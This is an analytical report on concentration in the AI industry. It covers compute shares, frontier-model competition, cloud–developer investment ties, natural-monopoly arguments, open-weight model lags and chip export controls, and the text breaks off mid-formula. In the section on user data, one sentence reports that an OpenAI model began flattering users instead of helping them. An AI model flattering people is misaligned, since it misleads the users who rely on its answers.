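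| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

The first two could easily be in the other order, since the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Together the five used about 6 million H100-equivalents, perhaps 30% of the world's total. The rest goes to cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many smaller AI companies. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years.

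### How many firms make frontier models?

Estimates for the model layer range from about twenty equal firms to three. The estimates differ mainly because analysts count different things.

Counting releases gives the lowest concentration score. Akimitsu uses a list of 164 frontier models released in 2025 and finds a developer-level HHI of around 490, the score that about twenty firms of equal size would produce. But 164 models a year is more than three a week, so the list must include many that were never among the most capable in the world. This method also counts a model that hardly anyone uses as much as the most popular model of the year.

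Counting usage raises the score to about 1,150. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the activity there and no other reached 16%. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably shop around more than most. The figures exclude people who open ChatGPT on their phones and companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Akimitsu accepts that this is a snapshot of one platform.

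Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only the developers of the very best models, which they list as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. Three firms with equal shares would have an HHI of 3,333. If the five developers in the table above made up the whole market, their shares of compute would give a lower HHI of about 2,200, which is still above the threshold.

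Goldstein and Salib nevertheless deny that the market is too concentrated, because they include more than frontier models in it. Companies such as DeepSeek regularly offer models that would have been among the best six months earlier, and train them for a fraction of the cost. If customers accept those models as substitutes, the three leaders compete with every company that makes them. Whether those companies can keep up is a separate question from how many sellers there are now.

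In 2026 MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. Silicon Continent argues that cheap open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. That is surely right for simple tasks, but many customers pay more than twenty times as much for Claude, so they evidently don't consider the cheaper model good enough for some of their work.

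The price gap also explains how open-weight models can be popular and earn little. Wheeler cites a study that found closed models earn about 96% of revenue. On OpenRouter in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of usage and American developers 33%. If every Chinese token cost as much as MiniMax's and every American token as much as Claude's, American developers would collect about 92% of the revenue from a third of the usage. Real prices vary far more than this, but the example shows how much usage and revenue shares can differ.

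The 96% figure is for closed models as a group, so it doesn't give any company's share. If three firms divided that revenue equally, they would contribute 3,072 points to the HHI, but ten firms would contribute only 922. Company figures for 2026 don't show which case is closer to the actual split. Anthropic told investors that it expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter, but Google and Meta put much of their AI into search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that neither publishes firm figures for what it earns from that. Calculating a revenue HHI for the whole market would therefore require guessing the AI revenue of two of its largest companies.

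In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts the developers whose models offer the best available performance at one or more price levels. Their number rose from two to eight over three years, and most models held that position for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

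These findings are consistent, and which one policymakers should use depends on the problem they want to solve. A small business that wants to summarise its emails has dozens of suppliers. A government worried about dangerous abilities that appear first in the most capable models has to deal with about three to five companies.

### Data

Concentration is harder to measure for data, because companies use much of their data themselves and never sell it. Developers need enormous amounts of text for *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which FTC staff compare to about 112 million novels.

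Developers have already trained on a large part of the public internet. Some of what people now post there is AI-generated, and training on it can make a new model worse. Good human writing that is not freely available has therefore become more valuable. Companies with large platforms have an advantage. Meta, for example, has trained models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Others buy licences from publishers. Developers also need people to rank a model's answers, and usually hire contractors to do it.

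Goldstein and Salib think the scarce input has changed since late 2024. Developers now make much of their progress through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts hard problems, a program checks its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires virtual environments full of problems with checkable solutions, which engineers can build without hundreds of millions of users. A popular chatbot therefore would not give its owner the self-reinforcing lead that Facebook got from its network of friends.

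The OECD is more concerned. It warns that exclusive data deals could shut out newcomers, and that companies with many users can improve faster by learning from them. The disagreement depends on how much usage records help engineers build better training environments. They should help somewhat, because they show what people want done and where the model fails. FTC staff left the question of how such data advantages affect other developers for future work.

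The limited evidence suggests that data is less concentrated than hardware. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, data suppliers score lower on concentration than both compute and model suppliers. But that study looks at relationships between companies, so it would miss a platform that keeps its users' posts for its own models.

### Investment ties between cloud firms and developers

An HHI calculation treats every firm as independent, which is only partly true in AI. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) examined every pair among 25 leading AI companies and found many partnerships between cloud providers and model developers. In January 2025, FTC staff described three of the largest partnerships, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over.

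| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money that cloud firms invested in AI developers came back as payment for computing, which FTC staff called "circular spending". The arrangement lowered the cloud firms' risk, because they could use the data centres themselves or rent them to others if a developer failed. In exchange, the developers got scarce chips at a discount.

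The investors also gained some influence. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud. Some partners shared technical plans and customer figures. According to the FTC, one cloud firm described what it learned as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure.

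All three cloud firms also make AI models, so each had a stake in a competitor. Google has the closest ties. It develops frontier models, owns shares in Anthropic, rents Anthropic computing power, and owns more AI chips than anyone else. If Google and Anthropic compete less than unrelated firms would, counting three frontier developers overstates the competition between them.

The partnerships may also have increased the number of competitors. One company told the FTC in internal documents that few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud firms were an important way to get enough compute. Without these partnerships, OpenAI and Anthropic might have fallen behind Google. FTC staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law. Britain's competition authority opened and then closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships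 with Anthropic.

Some of these ties have loosened as developers have added suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to control them. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon's and Google's clouds and has since also rented capacity from SpaceX.

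### Concentration by country

Companies in the same country may compete fiercely and still answer to the same government, so Akimitsu also calculates the model layer's HHI by country instead of by firm. It rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. The figure for 2025, the last full year, is more reliable. Chinese organisations released 48% of the models on Akimitsu's list that year and American ones 41%, so the HHI was at least 3,985.

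Compute is much less evenly divided between the two countries. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which does not count smuggled chips or computers that Chinese firms rent abroad. China still released nearly half of the listed models, perhaps partly because many of them were cheaper models some distance behind the frontier.

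Taiwan manufactures about 92% of the most advanced processors. China processes 90% of the world's rare earths and 93% of its graphite. It also produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives gallium a score of 9,804. National scores like this one are not strictly comparable with ASML's, since many Chinese refiners may compete on price, but they do measure how much of the supply one government could cut off.

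Geology explains only part of this concentration. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt, because companies built the refineries there. For each mineral with known reserves, Akimitsu finds that mining is more concentrated than reserves, and refining is more concentrated than mining. Other countries could build refineries, but it would take years, and established producers could undercut them.

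The index does not capture limits on electricity supply. New American power plants typically wait about five years for a grid connection, which can hold back a data centre even where many companies sell power.

### AI layers and their 1990s counterparts

Most AI layers have a rough counterpart in the early internet, but some of the differences affect which policies could work. Accelerators, for example, are similar to routers as products, but they keep customers in much the same way Windows did.

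| AI layer | Sellers in 2026 | Nearest 1990s counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Many | Websites and online shops | The company that supplies the model may sell a competing application |
| Frontier models | About three to five | PC operating systems | Microsoft had more than 95% of its market; no frontier developer is close to that |
| Models some months behind | Dozens | Dial-up access providers | Access providers needed a telephone company's line; anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model |
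| Data | No clear leader, but large platforms hold a lot | None close | Access providers did not need a large private stock of data to compete |
| Cloud computing | Three firms with 63% | Backbones | Large cloud firms own stakes in some customers and compete with them |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, with 60% to 86% | Routers | Routers followed shared public protocols; CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips |
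| Memory, packaging and lithography | Three firms, TSMC and ASML respectively | Local telephone lines | American regulators could order the Bells to share their lines; TSMC and ASML are foreign |
| Minerals | Mostly Chinese refiners | None close | A foreign government can block exports |

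## Will the concentration last?

A policy that works through a few firms fails once many others can do what those firms do. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. It had no such power over the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, which a month later unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said came close to Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

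Concentration could also deepen, in which case Wheeler's warning against waiting until dominance is complete would be a better guide than the light-touch tradition of holding off on regulation.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is:

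C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call such costs *subadditive*. Suppose training a model costs 10 and answering each batch of questions costs 1. One firm that answers six batches pays 10 + 6 = 16. If two firms answer three batches each, they pay 13 each, or 26 in total, because both have to train a model. If their models are equally good, competition pushes the price of a batch down towards 1, and neither firm recovers the 10 it spent on training. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its price.

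Goldstein and Salib trace the natural monopoly argument about AI to two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman. Narechania argued in 2022 that the average computing cost of a query keeps falling after training, so that AI applications "seem computationally subadditive", meaning that one firm could serve the market with less computing than several could. The first firm in a market may gain a further advantage by learning from its customers' behaviour before any rival can, which helps it improve its product and attract more customers. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early, because a firm that had already won the market would resist regulation harder.

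Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, noted that spending on compute for the largest models had roughly tripled each year. They argued that if the cost of a frontier model rises faster than the revenue it can earn, the market can support fewer and fewer developers, "creating a growing force towards natural monopoly". They did not predict that this would happen, because AI revenue was also growing and they could not tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

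Korinek and Vipra also explained why fierce competition today does not rule out a monopoly later. In the early 2000s, many online platforms lost money for years, each hoping to be the one that survived. Most ran out of money, and the few that remained earned monopoly profits. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Those prices benefited customers but left little to pay for training.

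### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib object first that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They guess that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion, and they put the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at about $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. On those figures, one firm would spend $6 billion to serve all these users, and two firms sharing them would spend $7 billion in total. One firm would still be cheaper, but the duplicated training is only a seventh of the two firms' total, which the revenue easily covers. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low running costs, and many of them compete.

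Goldstein and Salib's main argument is about *fast following*, which means matching a frontier model some months later at a fraction of its cost. Better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a developer with a much smaller budget can train a model that is nearly as good. They argue by analogy that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, the first railway in a region would not have kept its monopoly for long.

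Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will keep the leading companies ahead, since reinforcement learning depends so little on it. Too much training on users' preferences may even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI found that one of its models had begun flattering users instead of helping them. Korinek and Vipra had already accepted that user data was not the main source of better models, so the two sides disagree less about this than about training costs. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for some skills. A model might learn an electrician's job, for example, by watching through a camera and directing a person.

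The last part of the reply draws on work by Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that firms innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from a better product. Goldstein and Salib think AI is close to that point. In recent years, each frontier company has had a plausible claim to the best model. The leader can charge more until cheaper followers catch up, and then it has to improve again.

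These are good reasons to doubt that one company will be able to charge monopoly prices, but weaker reasons to expect many companies at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which competition holds profit margins to about 1%, yet four leading AI companies have automated 6% of the world economy. Customers would have little reason to complain about prices, but a government would still have only four firms to regulate or pressure.

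### The cost of catching up

The best-known example of fast following is DeepSeek's V3. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a clearly better model, for just over $5 million.

That is a twentyfold saving, but it came about 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If costs halve every eight months, a developer who waits only six months saves about 40%, so matching a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million. A follower can save more by accepting a slightly worse model or by avoiding experiments that others have already shown to fail.

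DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now reproduce a model like V3 for about $5 million. They are right about V3, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the leader needs new research as well as a new training run for each model.

Moonshot has not published the cost of Kimi K3. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that the company disclosed neither the number of chips it used nor the hours they ran. The article supposes that Moonshot had access to thousands of H100-generation chips, but probably not to large installations of Nvidia's newer systems. Even if that guess is ten times too low, Moonshot had a small fraction of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using in December 2025. Moonshot's engineers made up for some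 of this shortage by improving training efficiency nearly 2.5 times.

Staying at the frontier has become far more expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this pays for answering customers' requests, which is not a fixed cost. Still, the total is large enough that the $1 billion in Goldstein and Salib's calculation probably understates the current cost of competing for first place, especially once research is included.

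### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model on the market, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 93 days, the time since Anthropic first sold a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

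Other measurements use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and other computer-security skills. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* covers models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

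| Measurement | Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, June 2026 | Dborin | Just under 5 months |
| Computer security, 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Models for a consumer graphics card, 2025 | Epoch AI | A year or less |

Dborin's title was partly a joke. On one popular index the gap had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But the average over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat, and Dborin did not trust the line. Raschka happened to take the 93-day measurement on the day the line reached zero.

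Benchmarks can overstate or understate how far open-weight models have caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that every benchmark suits the models of its period. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the excitement about it in January 2025, but Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If so, open-weight models have become much more useful to businesses even though their average lag has hardly changed.

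The measurements also use release dates, and Raschka notes that companies may have had private models that reached the same scores earlier. If the leader waits longer than its rivals to release its models, its lead will look smaller than it is.

The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the US government persuaded American companies to stop publishing weights, the lag would therefore grow only if Chinese companies stopped too.

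### Falling prices

Buyers also benefit as each level of performance becomes cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could correctly answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

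*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier estimates ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The new figure is an average over several tests, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating it as exact.

The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter, compared with about 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. That fits Goldstein and Salib's account of temporary profits.

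But this is the cost of running a finished model, and it does not show how cheaply a rival could train one. The leaders also cut their own prices, and OpenAI made both of the models in the example above. The economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the frontier companies less than people think, because a customer who wants last year's performance for less money can often buy it from the same company. Prices could therefore keep falling at this rate while the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

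### The "Meek Models" result

If performance rises slowly with compute, a huge budget should eventually bring little advantage. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked this out mathematically. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. Earlier experiments had produced this formula for the loss after training with C FLOP of compute:

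L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute shrinks only the first term, because no amount of training makes human text perfectly predictable. The loss is about 1.80 with 10²⁶ FLOP and about 1.84 with a tenth as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year and a leader that starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make the same compute 2.8 times as effective. With these numbers, the gap in loss between them grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader then spends more than 300,000 times as much.

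Measured in years, however, the small developer falls further behind. After ten years, its $1,000 model is only as good as the leader's model from about year five. The gap in loss closes because each further year of progress lowers loss so little. This result therefore cannot explain why open-weight models have stayed only months behind. Their developers must have raised their budgets or improved their methods faster than the leaders did.

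The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning, which may teach a model skills that the text does not contain. They add that a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in ability. Learning arithmetic, for example, helps a model predict only the few tokens that involve sums. In a contest such as hacking against a defender, a tiny advantage could also decide who wins.

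Goldstein and Salib rely on the claims that returns to compute diminish and that reinforcement learning now drives progress, but the second claim weakens the support for the first. Most of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from predicting text, so it is less relevant to the frontier if developers now advance mainly by other means. Gundlach and colleagues also found mixed results. Models that are cheap to run quickly narrowed the gap with the best ones, but the gap seemed constant or growing for models with small training budgets.

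### When a short lead matters

A lag of a few months puts a follower slightly behind when progress is slow, and much further behind when it is fast. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag for open models means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long. If that length doubled every 1.1 months, the same lag would mean tasks 16 times as long.

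Korinek and Vipra describe how one company could speed up like this. AI models already help write the software for their successors. A company with a better internal model than its rivals can build its next model sooner, then use that one to move faster still. If each step is not too much harder than the last, the leader pulls away. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help, which Korinek and Vipra expect would create a large monopoly.

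The lag figures show no such breakaway so far. Dborin found that the average lag stayed flat. Raschka's figures put the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, though some models released between and after those two, including Amazon's, had longer lags. Followers can also use AI in their research, including products the leaders sell.

This is only partly reassuring, because all these figures cover public models. A company could keep its best model for its own researchers, and outsiders would notice the larger lead only when it released something. It would also have far more compute than most followers for testing the ideas its models produced. The feedback loop is the best argument that followers could stop catching up as quickly as they have recently, and governments might have little warning if that happened.

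### Distribution and the browser war

A company can match a rival's product and still lose the market. Browsers in the 1990s cost far less to develop than frontier models do, and Netscape had a good one before Microsoft did. Microsoft won largely because Windows gave it control over what came installed on most new computers.

Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, expects open AI models to end the leading companies' dominance, as open software once did on the web. Mozilla has an interest in that comparison, which is only partly right. Firefox did take users from Microsoft's browser, but Google's Chrome later won most of the market, with help from Google's search page and Android phones.

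Something similar could happen with AI assistants. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and Google and Microsoft have built AI into the email and office programs that people already use. Korinek and Vipra point out that users tend to stay with a service they know, and that flat monthly subscriptions discourage them from trying a second one. The winner need not have the best model, and Microsoft could do well in offices with one that is good enough.

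Software developers can switch more easily than consumers, since they can often direct their programs to another company's model with small changes. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026. Control of distribution therefore looks like a bigger barrier in the consumer market than in the developer market. It doesn't stop hackers, who can download an open model's weights directly.

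### Which concentration looks durable?

Concentration in chip manufacturing looks the most likely to last. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, but a rival to TSMC or ASML must build factories and machines that take years to perfect. Governments are paying for alternatives. The United States set aside more than $50 billion in 2022 and the European Union €43 billion in 2023, and China's latest chip fund is worth $47.5 billion. Even so, Korinek and Vipra expected access to compute to remain a bottleneck for years.

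Cheaper models do not weaken this layer much, because people still need hardware to run them. Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, so just loading them would fill some 70 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, expects memory makers to be the big winners whichever AI companies come out ahead. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, reports that analysts still expected demand for compute to rise after the launch.

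Nvidia's lead is less secure. Google and Amazon already use chips of their own design, and AMD and Intel are trying to gain market share. But most of Nvidia's competitors also rely on TSMC, so chip manufacturing could stay just as concentrated even if Nvidia lost much of its business.

Cloud computing will probably stay in the hands of several large companies. Frontier developers spend heavily on compute, which favours companies that can finance enormous data centres, and the largest owners have been increasing their share. But they also compete with one another, and nothing in their costs suggests that only one can survive.

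Applications will probably remain open to new firms wherever customers can switch easily. Consumer assistants are the most likely exception. Large platforms' data may become less of a barrier to new firms if reinforcement learning keeps reducing developers' need for it.

Frontier development will probably remain concentrated too, although the leading companies may change. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in third place on a leading ranking. So a newcomer can reach the frontier if it has billions of dollars, but few have that much, and the cost is rising.

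Particular abilities spread much faster. When only three to five companies can offer an ability, others can usually download a model that has it in three to seven months, and perhaps run one on a home computer after about a year. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before an ability spreads a "governance window". During this period, regulators can concentrate on a few organisations, and those organisations can work out safety procedures before powerful models are widespread. The window also gives those organisations time to accumulate power. A government that controls the supply of chips may have years to use its advantage, but one that restricts a frontier model can expect a comparable open-weight model within months.

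## Why could governments restrict AI chips when they could not contain encryption software?

An *export control* is a rule that requires a licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or foreign persons. In the 1990s the US government tried to use export controls to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it abandoned most of that effort in January 2000. Since 2022 it has used them to keep Nvidia's best AI accelerators out of China. Smugglers have got many chips into the country, but Chinese companies still own only a small share of the world's computing power.

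The main difference is that AI chips are physical objects. Anyone who has a copy of a program can make another for almost nothing, but nobody can copy a chip that way. Being physical doesn't by itself make a product easy to restrict, though, since the government also struggled to restrict ordinary computers in the 1990s.

### The encryption dispute

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the US government had a near-monopoly on the field. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, that ended as businesses began to want protection for data moving between computers and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign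 communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding such research. In 1979 it started talking to universities instead, and for a while both sides accepted a limited security review of new work.

The agreement broke down once companies wanted to sell encryption abroad. The government classed it as a munition, and from 1992 it gave software firms quick approval only for keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 computers and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The same machines would have needed 26 years to search every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to search every 128-bit key. Netscape used 128-bit keys in its American browser and 40-bit keys in the version for foreign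 customers.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but under an arrangement called *key escrow*, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Few people wanted a telephone whose key the government kept, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the escrow and keep the encryption.

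Strong encryption was already available for free. Phil Zimmermann had released a program called PGP in 1991, and within days copies were on computers abroad. The federal government spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed material. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

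The courts made enforcement even harder. Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department demanded a licence, as it would for a weapons sale, and Bernstein sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

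In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single review, and let programmers put most source code online after notifying the government. The department was responding to industry as much as to the courts. Vermeer cites evidence that American software firms had lost sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council had concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages".

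Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption. That is plausible, because the two companies that made most of the world's browsers, Netscape and Microsoft, both obeyed the limit. But the government could not stop anyone determined enough to look for PGP, and those were the people the NSA worried about most.

Export limits on encryption left users with weaker security for longer than intended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. The researchers broke one such key with about $100 of rented computing.

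### Supercomputer thresholds

The government also required export licences for powerful computers, which could not be copied like software, but it had to keep loosening those rules too. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1996 a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed US approval for any machine above 7,000 MTOPS. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit repeatedly, and in 2002 it reached 190,000, about 27 times the 1996 level, or a doubling about every 15 months.

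The US government had little choice but to keep raising its limits on computer exports, because ordinary machines kept catching up with them. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded one of the lower limits, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Buyers could also link many cheap computers into a powerful cluster. American firms designed most of the world's processors, but they sold millions of them through thousands of shops, so no licensing office could track each one.

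The officials had wanted to keep foreign weapons designers from reaching a fixed level of computing power, and licensing stopped working once an office server was that powerful. With AI chips, American officials aim partly to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, and a limit that rises with the technology can still do this. But the old difficulty returns if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls so quickly that an ability requiring a large cluster today will soon need only a few chips.

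### Four properties of governable compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the governability of AI hardware to four properties:

- *Detectability.* Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
- *Excludability.* A seller or a government can stop someone from having a chip.
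- *Quantifiability.* People can count chips, and can measure, report and verify how much computing they do.
- *Concentrated supply.* A small number of companies dominate several essential steps in making the chips.

Together, these properties let a government see who is building advanced AI and influence who gets the means to build it. Encryption code has hardly any of them, and model weights are somewhere between chips and encryption code.

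| Property | Encryption code | AI accelerators | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | No. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any PC | Large clusters are; a few crates of chips are not | Barely. Kimi K3's weights fit on one large hard drive |
| Excludable | Only until one copy gets out | Yes, apart from smuggling | Closed models, while the developer keeps them secure; open-weight models, no |
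| Quantifiable | Yes, by key length, but a longer key costs users almost nothing | Yes, by number and speed | Partly. Size and training compute are poor guides to ability |
| Few suppliers | No. One good programmer was enough | Yes: Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and three memory makers | Three to five at the frontier, dozens some months behind |

The main difference was that it is easier to deny people chips than software. The government could measure encryption strength precisely by key length, but that did not help once the encryption program PGP was on foreign computers. One smuggled program can be copied without limit, whereas every additional chip has to be smuggled too. Chips also age, so a country that cannot buy new ones falls further behind each year, even if it keeps all the chips it has.

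Concentration makes it more practical to keep chips from particular buyers, because licensing officials can follow the sales of one company far more easily than those of the thousands of shops that sold PCs. Concentration helps much less with detecting chips after the sale. Nvidia now ships millions of accelerators, and a box of them looks like any other box of electronics.

A government might restrict a closed model's weights much as it restricts chips, by dealing with the few companies that have them. If the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the government faces the same problem it had with PGP. Vermeer therefore warns policymakers against relying on control of software or weights. He notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came to concentrate on things inspectors could track, such as fissile material and missiles, because a nuclear secret that gets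 out can't be taken back.

### US chip controls since 2022

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in August 2022, and in October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published general rules. Controls on exports from the United States would not cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese one, so BIS also claimed authority over foreign products made with American technology, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. In 2023 BIS put two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries on a restricted list and told foundries to get a licence before supplying them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and it later restricted some older models.

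The first US export rules covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with a score called *total processing performance*:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

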